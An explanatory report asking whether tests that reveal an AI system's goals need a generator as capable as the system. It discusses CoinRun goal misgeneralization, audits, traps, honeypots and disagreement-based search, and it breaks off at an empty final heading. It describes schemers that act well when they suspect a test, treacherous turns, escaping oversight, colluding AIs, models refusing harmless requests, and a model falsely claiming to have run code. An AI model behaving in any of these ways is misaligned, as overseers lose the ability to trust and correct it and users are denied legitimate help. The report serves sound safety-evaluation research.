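# Does generating situations that reveal an AI system's goals require a generator as dangerous as the system?

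## What is a goal-divergent situation, and why would anyone need to generate one?

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its aims into it. A learning process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on a large stock of examples or practice tasks, and the developers then check that the finished system behaves as they hoped. Good behaviour on those cases doesn't settle what the system is aiming at, because several different aims usually fit it equally well. Those aims would lead to different behaviour only in circumstances that the training never included. Researchers in AI safety want to find such circumstances, and watch what the system does in them, before they arise in ordinary use. One argument is that only a second system as capable as the first could come up with them, which would leave the testers with two dangerous systems.

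In this report, the *target* is the AI system under test. The *generator* is whatever produces the test situations, whether a person, a short program, an AI model or a team of these. A *goal hypothesis* is an account of the target's goals that fits all its past behaviour. A *goal-divergent situation* is one in which two goal hypotheses predict different actions.

"Goal" is used here as in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which treats behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. The system need not represent the goal internally or have anything like a desire.

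H(x) is the action that hypothesis H predicts the target will take in situation x. Two hypotheses H1 and H2 both fit the record if, in every past case c, H1(c) = H2(c) and the target took that action. A new situation x is goal-divergent for the pair if H1(x) ≠ H2(x).

Several actions are often equally good for a real goal, so formal treatments compare whole sets of optimal actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment "ambiguous" between two goals when the same policies (complete rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both throughout training. Observing one action is sure to show which of two goals a system has only if no action is optimal for both.

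Some pairs of hypotheses have no divergent situation. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how far an observer can work out an agent's reward function, the numerical statement of its goals, from its behaviour. An agent that gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 points for reaching four different states will act exactly like one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, in every possible environment. The two functions differ only in scale and zero point, so it doesn't matter which is the true one. Amin and Singh distinguish this from experimental unidentifiability, where both functions explain the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. An experimenter who can choose the environments can resolve this second kind. If the experimenter can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions, a small (logarithmic)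 number of experiments is enough. The result is encouraging, but it assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that the experimenter has a complete list of the states.

### The CoinRun agent

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success. The example uses CoinRun, a simple video game built for such training. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. A program builds so many different levels that the agent cannot succeed by memorising moves.

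Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps, the agent reliably reached the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" are both goal hypotheses for this agent, and they predicted the same behavior on every level it had seen. Training it on another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not have distinguished between them.

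For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. It could still handle the enemies and obstacles, which matters because a confused agent reveals little about its goal. By contrast, when Shah and colleagues turned another agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. A useful test situation must be new in the respect that separates the hypotheses but otherwise familiar enough for the target to stay competent.

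Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Across 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, their agent got the coin in 59.13%. A policy that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way, so the agent's success rate is weak evidence that it was after the coin. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the remaining 3.63 points came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. (Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, so these percentages do not carry over to their runs.) Individual levels were more informative than the average. In one, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, though the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

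A level with a randomly placed coin is goal-divergent when the coin lies off the path of a policy that doesn't pursue coins. In more than half of the levels with randomly placed coins, such a policy picks up the coin anyway, so the outcome provides little evidence about either hypothesis.

A situation is divergent only for a particular pair of hypotheses about a system's goal. Langosco and colleagues saw that "go to the wall" would explain the agent's behaviour about as well as "go right". The wall hypothesis was plausible because the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values next to the end wall. Moving the coin cannot separate these two hypotheses, since both send the agent to the end of the level, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and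 kept moving right.

The generator in these experiments was a level randomiser, a piece of code with almost no intelligence. It was enough because people had already thought of both hypotheses and could see which feature of the level to vary. Langosco and colleagues also used this knowledge to make the agent pursue the coin far more reliably, by placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of testing to agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each evaluated in more than 250 environments outside its training.

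Two small grid-based games in Shah and colleagues' paper show the drawback of waiting for a divergent situation to arise instead of generating one. In one, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. The agent had created the divergent situation itself by playing well. In the other game, the agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was clumsy, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" led to much the same behavior. Once it became competent, it usually cleared the whole forest before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where a bare forest could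 not regrow, the agent still cut down the last tree and so had no later chance to learn.

### From noticing an ambiguous case to producing one

An earlier form of this task appears in the 2016 research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety. The agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists "inductive ambiguity identification" first among eight research topics. The problem is to build a learning system that can tell when its training data leave the right answer open, and that asks a person only in those cases.

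Taylor and colleagues introduce the problem with a parable that almost certainly never happened. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. The researchers then find that all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions of the story and traces its probable origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Even the 1992 text that Taylor and colleagues cite for the story introduces it as a "legend", as the passage reproduced in *Detecting Tanks* shows. People still tell the parable because it is easy to picture, and it does describe the problem correctly, but CoinRun is a better example because it is real.

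The agenda discusses a method called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has done well so far and compares their answers on each new input. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a version in which an input counts as ambiguous if two of the remaining hypotheses differ on it by more than a fixed margin. The learner then gives no answer, a person supplies the label, and the learner drops the hypotheses that the label contradicts. For the tank classifier, a bright picture of an American tank would be ambiguous.

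A learner of that kind has to wait for the bright picture to arrive. Taylor and colleagues also describe an active learner, which might synthesise an image of an American tank on a sunny day or, more realistically in their view, pick one out of a large pile of unlabelled photographs. Once the user labels the picture, the learner can rule out the brightness hypothesis. Producing a divergent case in this way is harder than recognising one, because the learner needs some idea of what to make or where to look.

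Both methods rely on the strong assumption that the correct hypothesis is already on the list. If it is missing, the remaining hypotheses can agree with one another and all be wrong, and the methods give no warning. MIRI's talk acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic, since any hypothesis a learner can hold is much smaller than the world. The known guarantees also cover only simple families of hypotheses, such as small finite sets.

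Armstrong and colleagues partly address the first difficulty. Their proprietary algorithm explored 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins, without reward information for those levels. It produced two candidate goals by itself, corresponding to "get the coin" and "go right". A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture of each. After that single choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm therefore generated the rival hypothesis, which a level randomiser doesn't do. But it used footage of levels in which people had already moved the coin because they knew what they were looking for.

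In MIRI's problem, the tank classifier is unsure what its user means and can ask the user, who has every reason to answer honestly. In a goal test, the tester is the one who is unsure, and can only infer what the target is aiming at from what it chooses to do.

### Red teams, adversarial training and audits

AI developers already search for revealing inputs, mostly under other names. A *red team* is a group of people or systems that looks for inputs that make the target behave badly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red-teaming as a pillar of AI risk assessment and notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. *Adversarial training* trains the target on the inputs found this way. In *ReSI* (2026), for example, automated attacks probe the latest version of a model in each round, and those that draw unsafe responses go into a dataset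 that guides the next round of safety training.

A red team looks for bad behaviour, whereas a goal-divergent situation is informative whichever way the target acts, because either action rules out a hypothesis about its goals. If the CoinRun agent had turned back for the coin, a red team would have had nothing to report, but the test would have been just as useful.

An *audit* is more like the CoinRun experiment. An auditor, often another AI model, invents a scenario and plays its users and tools while the target acts in it. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. People write short "seed instructions" describing what to investigate. The auditor model then makes a plan, sends the target messages, makes up the output of any tools the target tries to use, and can roll the conversation back to try something else. A separate judge model scores the transcripts.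 The pilot study ran 111 seed instructions against 14 models, and Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One of the pilot's findings has the structure of a goal-divergence test. Petri gave models routine office work inside fictional organisations, with evidence of wrongdoing buried in the files, and some of the models tried to report it to outsiders. Such a model may be trying to prevent harm, or it may be acting out a familiar story in which an employee finds an incriminating memo and goes to the authorities. Reporting serious wrongdoing is consistent with both explanations. In some scenarios, however, the "wrongdoing" was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Models sometimes tried to report that as well, and Anthropic concluded that narrative patterns may influence them more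 than a coherent drive to minimise harm does. This evidence is weaker than that from the permeable wall, because a model that had misread the file would also have reported the clean water, and Anthropic notes that current systems often misunderstand the information they receive.

### What changes when the target is capable

In CoinRun the testers could write down both hypotheses before they began, but with a more capable target they may know only which families of hypotheses to worry about. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes several kinds of motivation that would all produce the same behaviour in training. A "fitness-seeker" pursues reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A "schemer" performs well so that it will be deployed with influence it can use for some other long-term goal. A "kludge" is a bundle of habits that happened to score well in training,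 such as telling users what they want to hear. The schemer's long-term goal could be almost anything, so a tester who suspects scheming still does not know which feature of the situation to vary. The post also acknowledges that its model leaves out what a system might come to want by reflecting on its own motives, and that this reflection could turn out to be the dominant influence.

Wrong guesses also become more harmful. A CoinRun agent with the wrong goal misses a coin, while the post's schemer, once deployed, might disable oversight systems or steer the training of its successors. Testers would much rather discover that disposition in a staged situation than in a real one.

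A capable target may also suspect that the situation is staged, unlike the CoinRun agent, which had no notion of a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which Anthropic said made its scores harder to compare with those of other models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the audits more realistic. The action that best serves a goal depends on what the target believes about its circumstances, so a schemer that thinks the scenario is a test will do what a well-behaved system would do. For that target, H1(x) and H2(x) are again the same action.

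## Why would the generator have to be as capable as the target?

To learn what a capable target is aiming at, a tester needs a situation that the target believes is real and in which it would pursue a bad goal if it had one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, sketches the case for pessimism. Without good tools for looking inside a model, testers have to rely mostly on its behaviour. They most want to know what the model will do once it can escape or seize control, but they can't safely give it the chance. They can try to fool it into thinking it has the chance, but this will probably fail if it is smarter than they are. Carlsmith attributes this reasoning to people who worry about scheming. He finds the obstacle worrying but thinks it still leaves room for useful experiments.

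An obvious response is to have a second AI system, as smart as the first, do the fooling. The objection to that response has four premises:

1. The situations that matter are those in which the target has high-stakes options, such as escaping its developers' control.
2. A weaker mind cannot foresee the options that a stronger mind would see.
3. The target must take the situation for real, and faking the details is harder than spotting a fake.
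4. A generator able to do all this is dangerous for the same reasons as the target.

If all four premises are true, testers must trust one system of the kind they are testing before they can test another. The premises come from different texts, and some are better supported than others.

### High-stakes options

The first premise rests largely on the idea of a *treacherous turn*. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical case in which researchers test an AI carefully in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and release it because the results are excellent. The AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning and starts to reshape the world to suit its own goals.

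Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. The AI may have planned it from the start, behaving well while it gained strength. Or it may have had no such plan at first. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy will give helpful answers and earn money until it becomes clever enough to think of a better method, such as putting electrodes into the sponsor's brain. Early tests of this second AI would find no hidden plan, because none would exist yet.

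*Context disaster*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, quotes an analogy by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. On Wednesday somebody is due to give you a billion dollars, in a deal that would allow a con man to steal ten billion from you instead. On Tuesday you check this person's character by repeatedly asking for five-dollar bills. An altruist and a con man are about equally likely to hand them over, so the likelihood ratio is about 1:1 and your odds on Wednesday should be what they were on Monday. Tuesday's request is not a goal-divergent situation for this pair of hypotheses, however often you repeat it. The first such situation is Wednesday's deal, when it is too late to learn from the result.

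Yudkowsky was answering John Danaher, who worried that on this view no amount of empirical evidence could ever rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of evidence about the short-term results of outward behaviour, and said that testers would need other evidence, such as recordings of the AI's thoughts from before it first intended to hide them.

Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who gave his realm to two daughters because of how they behaved while he still ruled. It compares the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which engines switched on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Testers can drive a car on a real road, but they cannot give an AI a real opportunity to disempower humanity and see what happens.

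Safe testing gets harder as the target becomes more capable. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith points out that a sufficiently good manipulator is dangerous to talk to and a sufficiently good hacker is dangerous to run on ordinary computers, so fewer test inputs are safe. But he also notes that an AI has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. People make similar judgements about each other. For example, you can be confident that your best friend won't kill you, even if your friend has never had the chance.

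The premise is convincing for a target that plans ahead and hides its aims, but much weaker for one that does neither. The CoinRun agent revealed its goal when nothing was at stake, and a model with odd habits may do the same. Even a schemer's behavior depends on whether it believes it has a high-stakes option, so a fake option is enough if it convinces the target. Much of the argument therefore depends on the other premises.

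### Foreseeing what a stronger mind would see

When the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about a superhuman intelligence, the editor John Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. *Vingean uncertainty* explains why, using the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict exactly where it will move.

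Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than the moves that led to it. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities that you would assign to Deep Blue's moves. In any position, you would have the same expectations about either player's next move, but you would expect Deep Blue to be much harder to beat over a whole game.

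For a goal test, the coarser kind of prediction can be enough. To find out whether a chess program is trying to win or lose, a beginner can set up a position with checkmate available in one move and see whether the program plays it. This works even if the program is the best player in the world. The beginner succeeds because chess has few rules and both possible goals are already known. Testers of a general-purpose AI have neither a small set of rules to work with nor a known list of possible goals.

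Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes the harder case. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because the game is small enough for people to work out completely. But a machine that plays tic-tac-toe is also a physical object in a complicated world. If it could use its transistors as a radio, it might get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Someone who thought only about the game would never have tested for that.

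The same article also gives a reason to doubt that the generator must be as capable as the target. A system that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them, because it searches a part of the space that they handle badly. A generator weaker than the target might likewise find options that the target, or the testers, had missed. Premise 2 concerns what a weaker mind can reliably foresee, so it doesn't rule out a weaker mind sometimes finding an option before a stronger one does.

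*Context disaster* gives a semi-formal account of why new options matter. Let Π₁ be the set of plans an AI can find while it is weak, and Π₂ the wider set it can find later. U is the AI's utility function, which expresses its goals numerically. V measures what people actually value, with zero set at the outcome where they never run the AI. The problem arises when the plan in Π₁ that scores highest on U has an expected V above zero, but the plan in Π₂ that scores highest on U has an expected V below zero. For example, an AI that wants to produce smiles can at first make people smile only by doing its work well, but later it can give them heroin or stretch their faces with steel fingers.

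"Pursues U" and "pursues V" are then two goal hypotheses that fit everything the weak AI has done. To separate them, a generator has to offer a plan from Π₂ that is good for U and bad for V. A generator that can't think of heroin can't put it in the scenario. The formula for a treacherous turn differs only in that the AI, while still choosing from Π₁, already expects the long-run V to be below zero, though its programmers expect the opposite. That AI avoids heroin because it can foresee how the programmers would react, so a generator that has thought of heroin must also make the target believe that it would get away with it.

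A generator might have to find many such plans, each harder to find than the last. In one illustration, finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The 25th then takes a little over a year and the 35th about a thousand years, so searching a thousand times faster yields only ten more failures. The world is far more varied than any test programme and would keep producing failures that testers had missed. The doubling is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for the failures at issue here. But if anything like it is true, more searching of the same kind hardly helps, and testers need a generator that searches better. For this reason, some researchers who hope to make adversarial training work want an overseer much smarter than the model in training. They aim to build this overseer, perhaps through amplification, whereas in the four-premise argument the need for it is a reason for despair.

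MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, the most pessimistic of these texts, agrees that people could deliberately cause some problems early and study them while the AI is still weak. But it argues that this would help only if they correctly forecast all the later problems, managed to stage them, and found solutions that still worked on the more dangerous system. An AI changing its outward behaviour to deceive its programmers is a problem that appears at a high level of ability. *AGI Ruin* roughly estimates that around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after this one, assuming it is about the median in order of appearance. It acknowledges that this is a guess made without other information, so the estimate shouldn't carry much weight.

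Many tests also don't require testers to forecast every problem. Guaranteeing that a system will never fail takes a nearly complete list of problems, but a tester who only wants to know whether this target is a schemer needs just one situation that reveals its goals.

### Making the target believe it

Premise 3 is intuitive because a fake has to be right in every detail the target might check, while the target needs to find only one error.

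In the oldest example in these texts, the target has essentially no intelligence. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) retells a story from about twenty years earlier, when the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster, so after every mutation his system measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, then carry on as before outside the test.

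Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. The organisms could no longer tell the two environments apart, but some evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only part of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. In the end, Ofria tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated in real time any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

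This story gives the premise only limited support. It shows that a target with almost no ability can detect a careless test. But once Ofria noticed the giveaway, removing it was easy, and the improved test failed because the organisms behaved inconsistently, not because the test was unrealistic. Ofria also had complete control over the simulation's narrow set of inputs, whereas a model that reads emails and code has many more places to look for mistakes.

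Carlsmith calls inputs that fool a schemer into revealing itself "traps". To improve them, Carlsmith proposes training one model to distinguish simulated inputs from real ones, such as fake and real opportunities to change a laboratory's code. Developers would then train a second model to produce simulations that the first mistakes for real inputs, and repeat the process. Carlsmith suggests that the second model might need to be more powerful than the first, which is the closest the proposal comes to premise 3. The method can't cover full-scale opportunities to escape, because nobody can safely collect real examples of them. Carlsmith expects very sophisticated models to be difficult to trap, but thinks traps are still worth building because they could catch weaker schemers and would force stronger ones to spend effort checking whether each opportunity was real.

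There is a more general reason to doubt that traps can work forever. Taylor and colleagues argue that a safety method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing something it could discover. A trap depends on the system not knowing that the situation is a trap.

Some tests don't rely on fooling the target, so premise 3 doesn't apply to them. Carlsmith describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer the target a secure environment with plenty of resources and freedom to pursue whatever it wants. If the offer is good enough, a schemer might prefer it to a long and uncertain wait for power. It is hard to make an offer that the target both believes and prefers to scheming.

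### Four jobs for a generator

Generating a revealing situation involves four tasks: identifying rival goals the system might have, devising a situation in which those goals lead to different actions, making the situation convincing, and interpreting the result. A system that is bad at one of these tasks may be good at another. The CoinRun experiment required very little skill at any of them.

| Job | What it took in CoinRun | Premise that bears on it |
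|---|---|---|
| Thinking of the rival goals | People suspected "go right" | Premise 2, indirectly |
| Thinking of the situation | Move the coin | Premises 1 and 2 |
| Making it convincing | Nothing, since the agent had no notion of a test | Premise 3 |
| Reading the result | Watch where the agent goes | Premise 2, in a stronger form |

Premise 2 is about a stronger mind's options, and it doesn't establish that a weaker mind can't think of the stronger mind's goals. A goal can be simple even when the plans for reaching it are not. Testers may not even need to identify the goal. *AGI Ruin* itself defends instrumental convergence, the thesis that AIs with very different final goals would want many of the same things along the way, such as resources and freedom from correction. If that is right, a single well-made opportunity to grab power would reveal schemers with many different goals. But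 it would not reveal the AI that is about to discover electrodes unless somebody had already thought of them.

A generator can also think of a situation that it is unable to produce. Carlsmith gives the example of wanting to know how an AI would behave if somebody had factored RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography. Describing that situation takes one sentence, but nobody can produce the factors.

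Test results are hard to interpret when the testers don't understand what the target did. Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent whose winning strategies people would not recognise even if they saw them in advance. Someone from the 11th century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not know that it could cool a house. During a test, a target might likewise take a harmful action that looks pointless to everyone watching. Cold Takes describes a more ordinary version of the problem, in which developers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving them less often. The model may have become more honest, become better at deception, or learned to deceive only when nobody is likely to notice.

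But a tester who designed the situation has an advantage here. If the scenario contains an unguarded password that the target has no legitimate reason to use, the tester can see that the target used it without following the target's whole line of thought. A different person or system from the one that wrote the scenario can also do this checking. If no single job requires the target's level of capability, the generator could be a team in which no member is that capable.

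### Capability, opportunity and disposition

Even if some job requires a generator as capable as the target, premise 4 still needs an argument, because premises 2 and 3 concern only capability, and a generator is dangerous in the relevant sense only if it also has opportunity and disposition. *Capability* is what a system could do if it tried. *Opportunity* is what its circumstances allow, including the tools it can use and the people it can influence. *Disposition* is what it would choose to do with an opportunity.

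Premise 4 is fairly strong on capability. *AGI Ruin* argues that the best problem-solving methods carry over to problems nobody wanted solved, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. A generator that is good at inventing escape routes for a target to consider is probably good at finding its own. If it can fake evidence well enough to fool a very intelligent reader, it can probably deceive its users too.

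Testers can, however, give a generator much less opportunity to do harm than they give the target. A target may work for weeks with access to real accounts, while a generator could write scenarios on a sealed computer and pass them to a sandbox. *AGI Ruin* argues that an AI generally much smarter than people could probably escape just by producing outputs that people look at. That argument is about extreme cases, and it doesn't show that a generator roughly as capable as a slightly superhuman target could escape from a sealed machine by writing test scenarios.

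The testers were trying to discover the target's disposition. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, from Google DeepMind, is a direct attempt to measure this in models. The evaluations give a model an apparent opportunity to pursue instrumental goals, which are useful for many different ends, and check whether the model takes it. If developers trained the generator in the same way as the target, they have the same reasons to doubt the generator's disposition.

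A generator with bad goals could do damage without escaping, by writing tests that the target was sure to pass. *AGI Ruin* describes a hypothetical case of two AIs with different goals, one designing a machine and the other checking the design. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with the checker if the checker approves. This bargain depends on the checker verifying the commitment, which *AGI Ruin* says is beyond human-level intelligence. A generator could also deliberately do poor work without a bargain, but testers can look for that by hiding a known bad goal in a practice target and seeing whether the generator finds it.

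The conclusion of the four-premise argument also leads to a regress. If testers must check the generator's disposition before relying on it, and can do so only with a second generator of equal ability, they must check the second with a third, and so on. The regress stops at any generator the testers can trust for other reasons, for example because it is too weak to be dangerous, has no opportunity to act, or has internal workings they understand.

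## Can a less capable generator think of the right situation?

If premise 2 is right, and a weaker mind can't foresee all the options a stronger mind would see, then a weak generator can't write down in advance the exact circumstances in which a strong target would turn against its users. But it may not have to. It could use a different situation that the target would treat the same way, try a huge number of situations without knowing which will matter, or find out from the target itself what the target is waiting for.

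### Standing in for the real case

The idea of using a substitute goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote about red teams in 2016. The situation that worries the testers may be years away and involve technology that doesn't exist yet. But the target can respond only to what it notices, so a test case needs to match the future situation only in those respects. A shop owner who wants to know whether a cashier would steal if the security camera broke doesn't have to predict when it will break. The owner can run the test on any day, as long as the cashier believes the camera is off.

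Let φ(x) be the features of situation x that affect the target's choice. If φ(x′) = φ(x), the target will act the same way in x′ as in x, so a generator that could never have foreseen x can test the target with x′ instead. The coin's position had very little effect on the CoinRun agent's choices, so a few levels with moved coins were good evidence about thousands of others.

A more capable target notices more, so it would treat fewer substitutes as equivalent. The generator also has to know which details the target cares about, which brings back part of premise 3. It must still think of at least one case of the right kind, such as one in which the smile-producing AI could give people heroin.

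However, the generator doesn't have to name the option. It could give the target the real stock list of a hospital pharmacy and let the target work out what to do with it. The testers would then only have to notice that the target had ordered something it didn't need. This works if the scenario contains the right materials. Scenarios copied from the real world often do, because they include things whose uses the copier never considered, but scenarios the generator invents may not.

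In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano wrote that red teaming has serious problems and probably can't work on its own, though it could be combined with other techniques.

### Search in place of foresight

If a fraction p of the situations a random generator produces are divergent, it takes 1/p attempts on average to find one. For Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun levels, p was about 44.5%, so finding a divergent level takes about 2.2 attempts on average.

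By the same arithmetic, random variation has almost no chance of finding a very specific *trigger*, the condition that changes a target's behaviour. If the trigger is an exact sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences to try. Random variation works when revealing situations are common, or when the testers already know which feature to vary.

Feedback can make a search far more efficient. An evolutionary search tries many prompts, keeps the ones that bring out something odd, and varies those again. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated techniques to bring out more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour in language models. Nobody had planted these patterns, and the search didn't depend on a person predicting each one. For example, a search by Chowdhury and colleagues found prompts on which Qwen3.6, an open model, claimed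 to have run code that it hadn't (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*).

Searching over kinds of situation also helps, since each attempt then covers more situations. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for categories of user query that lead a model to violate the written description of its intended character. The categories are broad enough to include ordinary users' questions, whereas searches for individual prompts tend to produce strings that no real user would type.

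But a search guided by feedback needs partial successes to build on. If a target behaves perfectly until the exact trigger appears, every failed attempt gives the same result, so the search has nothing to guide it. A more capable generator gets no more feedback from such a target than a less capable one. Chowdhury and colleagues also note that surprising behaviours have become harder to find as models have improved, and often appear only after a model is in wide use.

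### Looking for disagreement

Testers who search without a hypothesis need some way to recognise a revealing answer, such as comparing several models. *Query by committee*, which Seung and colleagues proposed in 1992, works much like the KWIK learner described earlier, but replaces the list of hypotheses with several learners trained on the same data, so nobody has to write the hypotheses down. If the learners disagree on an input, it is worth asking a person about it.

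Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real use. For each pair, an AI model wrote a user request that forced a trade-off between the two values. In one, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. The researchers also produced versions in which the user plainly favours one value, because neutral requests rarely put much pressure on a model. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.

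Twelve leading models from four companies then answered the requests. For each request, another model wrote a scale from 0, for an answer that strongly opposes a value, to 6, for one that strongly favours it, and used it to score all the answers. The disagreement score D is the larger of two standard deviations, one for the twelve scores on each value. If six models score 2 and six score 5 on a value, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so any scenario that reaches the threshold has at least two models 3 or more points apart.

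Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most models. Some of the differences were between companies. For example, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency.

Disagreement between models also helped identify places where the developers' instructions left the right answer open. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the company's published rules for model behaviour, using the majority verdict of three AI judges. All five models failed the check in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. These figures are approximate, because any two judges reached the same verdict only about 70% of the time.

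The generators were Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which were also among the twelve targets. They produced tens of thousands of situations in which the targets diverged, so finding these didn't require a generator more capable than the systems under test. A weaker model can also be useful as a member of the committee. When a user asked for code using "unsafe" types, a standard feature of Rust, some larger models refused the request as a security risk, while the smaller versions correctly treated it as harmless. Comparing the answers exposed the larger models' mistake without the smaller models having to predict it.

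The method can't detect a fault when all the models respond the same way. OpenAI's models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach of the published rules, under which the models should present perspectives from across the range of opinion. Whether or not the refusals were right, the disagreement score couldn't have flagged them. If every model on a committee were a schemer waiting for the same kind of opportunity, they might all answer well and D would be close to zero. Models that share training methods and data are especially likely to share faults.

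The generators' safety measures, rather than a lack of ability, caused some gaps in the scenarios. These measures blocked many requests for scenarios about biological and chemical dangers, so the collection contains too few of them.

### Reading the trigger off the target

A target that will turn against its users when condition X holds must have some internal way to detect X. A tester who found that mechanism could learn what X is without thinking of it first.

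In Christiano's version of the argument, training makes a model intelligent by rewarding what it does on the training examples, so a part of the model that never does anything on those examples can't become intelligent. Skilful betrayal requires intelligence, so it has to use parts of the model that were already active during training and that would behave differently under other conditions.

Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens remove any humans who don't solve the problems faithfully, and after a few generations all the remaining humans do. Behavioural tests would suggest that these humans like mathematics. If the aliens could read their thoughts, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they are always checking for an escape route and would stop working as soon as they could escape.

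A tester who finds the check can't always stage the condition, since some conditions are easy to check but hard to produce. Bostrom's AI is also a counterexample to the argument. It thinks of electrodes only when it has more time or information, and until then it contains no check for whether it could use them. A tester who reads its thoughts before then will find the goal, but no sign of the situation in which the goal leads to harm.

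Testers can often easily let the target run for longer, which takes no imagination. Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent, for example, revealed its mistake in longer episodes. So the difficult cases are conclusions that the target would reach only after more thinking than any test allows, or after learning something the testers don't know. These cases could still be important, because a widely used system may do more thinking in its first week of use than it did in all its tests.

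### What an AI investigator can find

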